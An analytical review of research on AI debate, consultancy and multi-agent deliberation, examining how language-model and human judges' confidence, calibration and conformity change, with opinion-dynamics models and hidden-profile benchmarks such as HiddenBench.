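The study has no AUROC for all judges together before deliberation, so these figures alone can't show that deliberation reduced discrimination. Discrimination was probably weak but positive beforehand. In the panels of three copies, judges with correct beliefs were right about 97 percent of the time after the debate, and those with mistaken beliefs about 4 percent. Most right answers therefore belong in the top left cell of the table and most wrong ones in the bottom right, and confidence in those cells differs by only 3.5 points. Deliberation then raised the confidence of judges with mistaken beliefs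 by 1.7 to 3.5 points and changed that of the others by between −0.7 and +0.4, which is enough to remove most or all of the difference.

The voting results also suggest that confidence was informative earlier. Carro and colleagues weighted the model judges' votes with a rule from *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), which was designed for models whose confidence clusters near the top of the scale. A confidence of 100 gets a weight of 1, 90 to just under 100 gets 0.8, 80 to just under 90 gets 0.5, above 60 and below 80 gets 0.3, and 60 or below gets 0.1. One judge at 90 therefore outvotes two judges at 75, by 0.8 to 0.6.

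In panels of seven copies that voted without deliberating, the weighted vote was right 63.1 percent of the time before the debate, compared with 52.5 percent for a plain majority, so more confident judges must have been right more often. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 62.1 percent of the time and the plain majority 56.3 percent, which reduced the advantage of weighting from 10.6 points to 5.8. This suggests that the debate itself made confidence less informative. Part of the change may instead come from the fixed steps in the weighting, since a judge that drops from 82 to 78 loses two-fifths of its weight, while one that drops from 88 to 84 loses none.

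### Judges who switched and judges who held

In the homogeneous panels, judges who changed their answer during deliberation lost 3.6 to 3.8 points of confidence, and those who kept it gained 2.0 to 2.4. Such a pattern improves discrimination only if the new answers are wrong more often than the old ones. The published rates of switching make it possible to check:

| Panel | Changed answers that were right | Kept answers that were right |
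|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 48% | 50% |
| Seven copies | 36% | 49% |
| Three, diverse | 64% | 63% |
| Seven, diverse | 69% | 63% |

In the panels of three copies, a changed answer was almost as likely to be right as a kept one, so the judges had little reason to be less sure of it. The loss of confidence was better justified in the panels of seven.

In the diverse panels, judges who changed their judgments gained 1.1 points of confidence. The panel averages imply that judges who kept theirs gained about 1.7 points in panels of three and 0.4 in panels of seven. Higher confidence after switching made sense in the panels of seven, where 11.1 percent of all judgments changed from wrong to right during deliberation and only 5.1 percent changed from right to wrong.

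Whether judges in the homogeneous panels changed their answers depended heavily on which side had more votes. In panels of three copies, 25.1 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2 percent of those in the majority. Correct answers had no advantage in the homogeneous panels. In panels of seven copies, 16.5 percent of correct minority judges gave up the right answer, and 8.6 percent of mistaken minority judges adopted it. In diverse panels of seven, 11.1 percent of correct minority judges gave up the right answer, and 27.8 percent of mistaken ones adopted it.

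When panels had to reach a consensus, the share of minority judges who switched rose to 53.8 percent in panels of three copies of the same model, and accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during deliberation. The researchers didn't ask the judges for their confidence after these discussions. They also can't tell whether diverse panels did better because of their different models or their demographic profiles, since those panels always had both.

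### How much of the fall is deflation

How a debate affects single judges varies considerably between models. The table below compares the average confidence of judges with correct beliefs, who were right at least 93 percent of the time after the debate, and judges with mistaken beliefs, who were right at most 27 percent of the time. A wider gap means that confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

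| Judge | Correct belief, before and after | Mistaken belief, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.6, 82.2 | 82.8, 79.9 | 3.8, 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.6, 80.3 | 77.2, 75.2 | 9.4, 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8, 87.6 | 86.6, 83.5 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9, 94.2 | 94.3, 87.8 | 3.6, 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.1, 95.9 | 95.8, 87.4 | 1.3, 8.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 fit the description of deflation. Their confidence fell in both groups, and fell slightly more in the group that was nearly always right. But Gemini 3 Flash lost 8.4 points of confidence when its belief was mistaken and only 1.2 when it was correct. Its accuracy barely changed, so the debate seems to have made it less sure of its wrong answers without getting it to abandon them. This is a real gain in discrimination that an average over both groups would hide. The homogeneous panels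 contained only Claude Sonnet 4, so their results may reflect that model as much as panels in general.

Most of the fall in confidence also depends on the assigned beliefs. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell by 1.4 points, while the other four models in the table changed by between −0.1 and +0.8 points. Claude's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, so it went from nearly calibrated to almost six points overconfident. Judges with an assigned belief were told to answer authentically from that perspective but were allowed to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that reads good arguments against a belief it was told to adopt could plausibly report less confidence without having learned how likely it is to be right.

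It is also unclear whether the debate caused the fall. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence dropped by 3.7 points after a debate on the question, but by 6.0 points after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned side and answers the judge's questions. It dropped by 5.1 points when the debate was about one subtopic and the judge then answered a question about another. Those debates were still relevant to the judge's general belief, but their arguments didn't directly address the second question.

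A change in the prompt is another possible cause of the drop in confidence. Before the debate, judges only had to give a choice and a confidence level. Afterwards, they were also told to think step by step and assess the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments. No judge received the second prompt without reading any arguments, so the study can't separate the effect of more careful reasoning from that of the debate.

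The smallest models stayed highly confident even when they were often wrong. Gemma 3 4B kept a confidence between 93.5 and 99.9 in every condition, even when its accuracy dropped sharply. Without an assigned belief, it was right 68 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27 percent when it came second. Qwen2.5-7B became more confident as it settled on wrong answers. In one setup with mistaken beliefs, its accuracy fell from 31 to 4 percent while its confidence rose from 93 to 98.

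### Human judges

Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. About 21 percent switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4 percent switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their average confidence rose less than their accuracy, from 58 to 68, so their overconfidence fell from 17 points to 10.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on calibration. The accuracy of the 80 people who heard from a single AI went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73. This inflation suggests that hearing an opponent's objections is an important part of why the debates helped people.

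People's confidence after a debate also helped identify their better judgments. Across those who judged alone and those who would go on to deliberate, 61.3 percent of answers were right, compared with 74.0 percent of answers with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0 percent of those at 85 or above. Only 28 percent of answers reached 85, and even these were overconfident by at least ten points on average. The calculation covers only confidence after the debate, so it doesn't show that the debate made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

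When people then discussed the debate in small groups, their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0 percent before, 62.2 percent after). Heath and Gonzalez found a similar pattern when people predicted sports results.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by people's stated confidence, without the step rule used for the models, raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. This was the highest final accuracy of any human protocol, but its advantage over a plain majority was only two groups out of 72. The 19-point gain under either vote also overstates what people learned, because individual accuracy rose by only 13 points. A majority vote is less accurate than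 its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so it magnifies a change that crosses 50 percent.

An earlier experiment found a similar advantage for debate on questions about which people have stronger opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The final Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy.

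Better answers explain only about 0.03 of that difference, so people's confidence was also much more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still too high. Giving every answer in the debate group a confidence of 70 percent would have scored 0.210, better than the judges' own estimates.

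## Conformity and anchoring as causes of confidence change

Most experiments so far do not show why confidence changed. Carro and colleagues' model judges, for example, may have lost confidence because of the debate or because of the more demanding prompt that came with it. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one part of a discussion at a time, such as the peers' answers, the reasons behind them or the agent's view of its own first answer.

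Conformity and anchoring are two possible causes of confidence change that would make the new confidence less informative. Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it, not because of the reasons they give. Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value, such as one's own first view or a number seen from others. Experiments on conformity have mostly measured changed answers, so they provide limited evidence about confidence.

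### Peers compared with irrelevant text

*The Cost of Consensus* tested teams of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B) on difficult mathematics problems and university-level exam questions. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In debates, agents saw their own previous answer and the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasons of all nine peers. In a self-correction condition, they got the same request to revise but nothing from peers. In another condition, they got reasons that agents had written about unrelated problems.

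Self-correction shows what further attempts change on their own. The irrelevant reasons make the prompt longer without adding anything about the question, so they show the effect of extra text. Whatever difference remains between irrelevant text and debate comes from what the peers wrote about the question. (The separation isn't perfect, because reasoning about one arithmetic problem may help with another.)

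Ministral's mathematics results show why both controls matter. The team's most common answer was right 48.3 percent of the time after self-correction, 31.3 percent after irrelevant text and 20.7 percent after debate. More than half of the drop from self-correction to debate therefore also occurred with irrelevant text. For Qwen, irrelevant text did best, at 63.2 percent, compared with 61.0 percent for self-correction and 58.8 percent for debate. Debate did worse than self-correction for all three models on both benchmarks, though Llama's differences could be due to chance.

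The researchers report that agents adopted the majority answer between 26.5 and 85.5 percent of the time, but these rates overstate conformity. They seem to include every agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority, even if the agent already held that answer. Qwen had the highest rate, 85.5 percent, on the exam questions, where an average of 87.2 percent of a team's agents agreed before seeing any peer's answer. With irrelevant text, the "adoption" rate on these four-option questions was about a quarter, as expected by chance.

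The level of agreement in the last round is better evidence. On mathematics, 83.5 percent of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0 percent after self-correction and 71.4 percent with irrelevant text. The figures for Llama were 67.6, 46.5 and 40.1 percent. Agreement also grew with the number of peers each Qwen agent saw. On the exam questions, it rose from 81.6 percent with two peers to 85.4 with four and 90.1 with nine, while accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, agreement on mathematics was 96.5 percent after debate and 79.3 percent after self-correction. Only Ministral's agreement fell with debate, from 55.2 to 42.3 percent on mathematics.

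So debate with peers usually made agents agree more without making the team more accurate. Its effect on confidence is harder to see, because 78.5 to 95.6 percent of confidence scores were already 100 before the agents exchanged anything. In every case, average confidence after debate was within two points of its level after self-correction. The table shows how many points more confident right agents were than wrong ones in the last round.

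| Model and task | Self-correction | Irrelevant text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Ministral, mathematics | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen, exams | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama, exams | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ministral, exams | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six cases. The researchers attribute this to conformity, which they think raises confidence on right and wrong answers alike. But irrelevant text narrowed the gap about as much, and more for Qwen. Agents can't conform to answers about a different problem, so conformity is unlikely to be the main cause. A longer prompt could also narrow the gap, as could anchoring on high confidence scores if the irrelevant messages included them.

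Overconfidence can also grow without a change in confidence. Ministral's average confidence on mathematics was 98 percent after both self-correction and debate, but 37.3 percent of individual agents were right after self-correction and only 14.4 percent after debate.

Agents saw their peers in order of confidence, which could also have distorted the results, because the most confident peer always came first and may have had extra influence. The researchers didn't test a random order, but they think this mattered little because agents in many teams had identical confidence scores, which made their order arbitrary.

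### Which answers change without peers

Hao and colleagues found that 37 percent of GPT-4o's answers changed without any peers, and they also sorted the changes by what prompted them. They made three separate requests, each starting from the same 5,200 first answers to questions on which copies of the model had disagreed. The first asked the model to reconsider alone, the second showed it its peers' answers, and the third showed it their answers and reasons. A change counted as conformity if the answer stayed the same in the first request but switched to a peer's answer in the second. If the answer stayed the same in both and switched to a peer's answer only in the third, the change required the peers' reasons.

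| What it took to change the answer | Share of all answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 32.4 percent of answers never changed, and 2.8 percent fit none of these patterns. Reconsidering alone led to a net gain of 275 right answers, and conformity to a net gain of 54. The changes that needed reasons led to a net loss of 20, which is surprising if discussion is worthwhile because of the reasons.

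Individual agents were still somewhat more accurate with peers. They were right 42.2 percent of the time after reconsidering alone, 44.5 percent after seeing peers' answers and 45.9 percent after seeing peers' reasons. But the majority vote over all 4,900 sampled questions was right 77.35 percent of the time both after reconsidering alone and after seeing reasons. Conformity would produce this pattern, because agents that join a majority become as accurate as the majority without changing the vote. Llama's mathematics results in *The Cost of Consensus* are similar. Individual accuracy was 36.9 percent after debate and 32.2 percent after self-correction, but the team's answer was no more accurate after debate.

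Some of the apparent conformity may be random, because GPT-4o's answers vary from one request to the next. If every answer had a 37 percent chance of changing in each request, 23 percent would stay the same when agents reconsidered alone but change when they saw their peers' answers. The actual figure was 21 percent. Random changes probably explain less than this suggests, because some answers are much less stable than others. Of the answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 55 percent also changed without them. Asking agents to reconsider alone a second time would have measured the random part directly.

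A controlled test by Hao and colleagues shows, however, that peers' answers matter. They chose 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it after reconsidering alone. They then showed the agent made-up answers from four peers, without reasons. The agent answered correctly 5.6 percent of the time when no peer gave the right answer, 14.0 percent when one did, 61.2 percent when two did and 89.2 percent when three did.

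Following the majority can be reasonable, since the majority is often right. When Hao and colleagues compared answers with equal support among peers, agents adopted right answers about nine percentage points more often than wrong ones. Adding reasons made agents switch more often to both right and wrong answers, but the gap was still about eight points, so the reasons didn't help them choose better.

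A bad argument can still persuade a model. In another test, Hao and colleagues selected questions on which agents seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 percent of the time when it came alone, 78 percent when it came with generic text that never addressed the question, and 87 percent when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20, 12 and 37 percent. Compared with the answer alone, the wrong argument made both models more likely to switch, while generic text made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely.

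An agent's confidence did little to protect it from conformity. Before the exchange, agents stated an average confidence of 96.7 percent in answers they later changed to match their peers' and 97.4 percent in answers they never changed. Hao and colleagues also fitted models to predict when agents would switch from right answers to wrong ones. A model using only how the peers' answers were split reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a model using features unrelated to peer pressure, including confidence, scored 0.48, no better than chance. They analysed confidence only before the exchange, so the experiment explains changes in answers but not in confidence.

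### A second round with the same evidence

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tracked the agents' confidence from one round to the next. Three agents running GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim. Ji prompted them to act as a skeptic, an advocate for the claim and an expert on the subject. They read the same text, answered alone, read each other's arguments and answered again. Ji used 1,950 examples from six benchmarks and ran each example in all six speaking orders.

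Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether the answer was right. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 percent of the time, less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. Confidence was still a poor predictor of correctness after the exchange, but it was better than before, with the AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606.

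The correlation of 0.69 may reflect anchoring, but a calibrated agent would also have kept its confidence about the same. The agents received no new evidence, and most of what they wrote in the second round closely resembled what they had written in the first. Anchoring would be a better explanation if confidence stayed the same even after a peer pointed out something the agent had missed, but Ji didn't test this.

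It's also unclear whether the peers caused the rise in AUROC, because Ji has no confidence scores from agents that answered a second time alone. Reading the earlier arguments does seem to have been useful. In one comparison, on a benchmark of Wikipedia claims, agents that saw them were right 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for agents that didn't.

Panels also tended toward "unsupported" when the skeptic spoke first and toward "supported" when the advocate did. On a set of scientific claims, accuracy varied from 73.2 to 81.2 percent depending on the speaking order. This looks like anchoring on the first argument. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, where all the copies had the same role, shuffling the order of the peers made almost no difference.

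### Why averaging keeps opinions within their starting range

Mathematical models of opinion dynamics make anchoring more precise. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, people move part of the way toward the views of those they hear from in every round. Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back toward each person's starting view. If x_i(0) is agent i's starting probability for some answer and x_i(k) its probability after k rounds, then

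x_i(k + 1) = λ m_i(k) + (1 − λ) x_i(0).

Here m_i(k) is a weighted average of the agent's current probability and those of the agents it hears from. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's openness to influence. If λ is 0, the agent's probability stays at its starting value, while a λ of 1 gives that starting value no separate weight in the update.

Suppose three agents start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for the same answer. Each hears from both others, m is the plain average of all three probabilities, and λ is 0.6. The average is 0.70, so the first agent moves to 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.66. The second stays at 0.70, and the third moves to 0.74. Their average is still 0.70, so every later round gives the same three values.

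These agents' probabilities can't go above 0.80 or below 0.60 in any round. Each new probability is a weighted average of numbers already within that range, and a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

This makes the rule a poor guide to what agents should believe. If the three agents had independent evidence about a question that started at even odds, they should all end at 93 percent, well above where any of them started. The rule also can't explain why a group that agrees at 95 percent would fall to 80. It describes people who move toward each other's estimates, as in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, where estimates converged but their average didn't become more accurate.

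### Confidence that leaves the range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models' probabilities often move outside the range they started in. Three copies of a model received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five diagnoses out of 42 diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. In one discussion among copies of Llama-3.1-70B, the copies began with almost the same view, and the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

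To account for this, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor, b_i, which they interpret as the belief the model holds apart from the discussion. The new rule is

x_i(k + 1) = x_i(k) + α Σ (x_j(k) − x_i(k)) + β_i (b_i − x_i(k)),

where the sum covers the agents j that agent i hears from. The term with α pulls the agent toward its neighbours, and the term with β_i pulls it toward its anchor. If the anchor equals the starting view, opinions stay within the starting range, as they do under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. If it lies elsewhere, they can leave.

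If the same three agents start at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and all have a hidden anchor of 0.95, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.35, their average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.79, 0.84 and 0.88 over three rounds. After two rounds, all three are above 0.80, the highest starting value.

No one can observe the anchors, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated them from the recorded probabilities. They ran three discussions for each of ten diseases, fitted the rule to two, and used it to predict the changes in the third. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always predicting the average change.

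| Model | Discussions that left the range by more than 0.10 | Prediction score, hidden anchor | Prediction score, Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | −0.94 | 0.12 |

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the hidden anchor clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. With a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, about 75 percent of discussions left the range for all three models, but random variation could also produce that figure. Each discussion has three starting probabilities for the correct diagnosis and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen varied randomly around the same level, the highest would be one of the later fifteen in 83 percent of discussions.

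Llama's probabilities drift in a repeatable direction for a given disease, but the results don't show that a hidden belief causes the drift. A model might state higher probabilities whenever someone asks it again, even without a neighbour. Or it might treat a neighbour's agreement as new evidence, which would push confidence past the starting range without any anchor. Pokharel and Dantu compared their rule only with forms of averaging, and they didn't test agents that reconsidered alone. The drift also didn't make Llama better at diagnosis. Its agents' average probabilities favoured the right disease at the end of 43 percent of discussions, compared with 57 percent for each of the other models.

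### An agent's own answer and someone else's criticism

The most direct evidence on anchoring comes from an experiment that sometimes hid a model's first answer from it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from the token probabilities. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".

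The second request also contained advice from a fictional language model. The adviser agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out, and the prompt stated how often it was right, from 50 to 100 percent. The stated accuracy makes it possible to calculate how far confidence should move. If the model is 80 percent sure and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, the odds that the model is right should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, which lowers its confidence to about 63 percent.

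The table shows how many percentage points the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the calculated value.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer blanked out | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agreed | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagreed | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the model was shown neither its first answer nor any advice, its confidence was almost exactly right, so asking twice did not by itself distort it. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although that answer contained no new information. In that condition, the model changed that answer only when the adviser disagreed.

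Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement from the adviser lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should. In the example, the drop from disagreement would take confidence from 80 to about 37 percent, and the model would switch. Even when the prompt described the adviser as right 50 percent of the time, which is chance, the model switched more often than not unless its first confidence was above 77 percent.

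The two errors partly cancelled when the model could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed. The model changed its answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when its first answer was hidden, and its confidence ended only 8.6 points too high. Two large errors in opposite directions can therefore produce an average that looks nearly calibrated.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model would stick to any answer it saw. When they attributed the first answer to a different language model, showing that answer made no significant difference to how often the model changed its mind. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The model was also not simply copying, since it changed its answer about three-quarters of the time when the researchers substituted a wrong one in a trivial task, choosing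 the even one of two numbers.

GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies, but a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. The experiment also lacks much of a real discussion because the adviser gave no reasons and spoke only once. The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes were independent of the model's, although according to the prompt both had learned from the same data. If their mistakes overlapped, agreement should have raised confidence even less than calculated.

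In most panels, agents see their own previous answers. If these results carry over, agents that agree should become too confident, as they did in Vamosi and Forkert's discussions of causal questions. Overreaction to disagreement could also help explain why Carro and colleagues' judges lost confidence. A balanced debate includes arguments for and against the judge's answer. If judges give the opposing argument too much weight, they will lose confidence whether their answer is right or wrong, which would be deflation. Carro and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

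### How an experiment could tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different pattern, and a researcher can test for it by changing one thing that the agent sees.

| Cause | Expected change in confidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A second attempt | The same with and without peers | Ask the agent to reconsider alone |
| A longer prompt | The same with relevant and irrelevant text | Use reasons from another problem |
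| Conformity | Depends on how many peers agree, whatever their reasons | Vary the number who agree and give no reasons |
| Good arguments | Rises more for right answers than for wrong ones | Replace the reasons with generic text |
| Anchoring on one's own answer | Too high, with too little response to peers | Hide the agent's first answer |
| Anchoring on peers' numbers | Moves toward any number shown | Show random numbers or none |
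| Overreaction to criticism | Falls too far, on right and wrong answers alike | State how often the critic is right |

Researchers have used most of these tests, but not together. Hao and colleagues separated peers' answers from their reasons but did not track confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence, but with a single adviser that gave no reasons. Fan and colleagues replaced a partner's confidence with random numbers, but only for agents trained to use a partner's confidence. Some forecasting panels share members' reasons but hide their numbers, which removes one source of anchoring.

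A combined experiment would record each agent's probability for every option before any exchange. It would then question the agent again in separate requests, all starting from that same record. Each request would show or hide the agent's first answer, and would include no added text, irrelevant text, peers' answers alone, or peers' answers with reasons. The condition with no added text should run at least twice to measure how much confidence varies at random. Comparing AUROC and recalibrated Brier scores across the conditions would show which parts of the discussion add information.

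Even this design can't separate conformity from a sensible response to agreement, because both raise confidence as more peers agree. To tell them apart, the researcher needs to know how often the panel's answers are right at each level of agreement. If past answers with three agreeing peers were right 85 percent of the time, a rise in confidence from 75 to 85 percent is justified, but a rise to 95 percent is too large.

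## Hidden profiles, where members hold different facts

Agreement is weak evidence when everyone agrees for the same reasons. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each group member knows some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the private facts.

### Three members and two candidates

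*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with three people choosing between candidates A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although A is the better choice.

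To turn this into probabilities, suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better candidate at the start, and each fact independently doubles the odds for the candidate it favours. What the members should believe then depends on how many private facts they mention:

| Private facts each member mentions | Facts each member then knows | Justified confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 for A, 4 for B | 33% |
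| One | 5 for A, 4 for B | 67% |
| Both | 7 for A, 4 for B | 89% |

As the facts come out, the members' confidence in B should fall below 50 percent, and they should become fairly sure of A. If a study stopped the discussion partway, researchers might see only the fall in confidence and mistake it for deflation.

If the members exchange only their opinions, each learns that the other two are 67 percent confident in B. Treating all three opinions as independent evidence gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent for B, when they should be 89 percent confident in A. The discount that Elahi and colleagues fitted for overlapping evidence can't correct this, because it only moves confidence toward 50 percent, and confidence in B should be below that. Weighting votes by confidence fails too. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three people all know the same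 two incriminating facts about a suspect, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each leans toward guilty, so a weighted vote convicts, although the five facts together favour acquittal.

The confidence numbers would be enough if the members knew which facts they shared. The shared facts alone, four for B and one for A, justify 89 percent for B. Each member states only 67 percent, so each must have private facts that favour A. With L for the log-odds of B, the pooled value is

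L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ − 2 × L_shared,

because adding the three opinions counts the shared facts three times. Measured in doublings of the odds, this is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 × 3 = −3, or 89 percent for A. But members of a real group usually don't know what the others know, so they have to exchange the facts themselves.

### How often human groups fail

Stasser and Titus tested this with groups of four students, who chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, only 18 percent of 38 groups chose A, although each group had all the facts between them. Participants knew that other members of their group might have different information.

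Discussion made members' preferences worse. In the version where most members first preferred candidate B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent and support for A fell from 25 to 20 percent. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most members had already known. All seven groups that chose A even though the facts were divided among members had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

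Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. If that ratio refers to odds, groups that succeed 80 percent of the time with all the facts would succeed 33 percent of the time with divided ones. If it refers to success rates, they would succeed 10 percent of the time with divided ones.

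### Why the private facts stay private

A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, even if nobody is biased. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability p, a fact known to n members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 0.3, a fact that all three members know has a 66 percent chance of coming up, and a private one has a 30 percent chance. In the example with two candidates, the discussion would include on average about 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, so it would sound evenly balanced although the full list favours A by seven to four. In a group of seven, the chance would rise to 92 percent for a shared fact but stay at 30 percent for a private one.

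Extra time on shared facts doesn't seem to help. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about shared facts than private ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed. Repetition may even do harm, since people often fail to correct for having heard the same argument several times, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

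Members also tend to mention facts that support their first preference, and that preference affects how they judge new facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job applicants, then the record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best applicant, so sharing all the facts may not be enough for people to choose well.

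A third cause is that groups often exchange preferences before facts. If all three members begin by saying they favour B, they appear to have nothing left to discuss. Early disagreement can keep the discussion going. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports an experiment with 135 groups of three. Groups that started with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded, and groups that started divided did better. But when Stasser and Titus split first preferences between the two weaker candidates, only 12 percent of groups chose A, compared with 24 percent when most members favoured B. With about 20 groups in each condition, that difference could be chance, but the result gives no sign that disagreement helped.

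### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models that was first released in May 2025. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out West City, but together they do. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

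The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people and generated 57 with GPT-4.1. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time when given one agent's share. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, all now old, with each group made up of copies of one model. For comparison, 24 groups of four people discussed the three tasks the researchers had written, in a text chat for fifteen minutes.

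The last two columns divide each group's errors into reasoning failures, where a single agent given all the facts also gets the task wrong, and pooling failures, where that agent gets the task right but the group doesn't. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | One member with all facts | Errors from reasoning | Errors from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
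| People, three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 | 31.0 |
| All 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2 to 21.7 | 30.1 | 80.7 | 19.3 | 50.6 |

Failure to pool facts reduced the models' accuracy more than faulty reasoning did, while the reverse was true for people. The generated tasks have at least three options, so the models' average of 30.1 percent after discussion is no better than guessing among three. Part of this difference between people and models comes from how the tasks were selected, since the researchers discarded generated tasks that GPT-4.1 couldn't solve with all the facts. But GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern on the three tasks that people also attempted, which weren't filtered this way.

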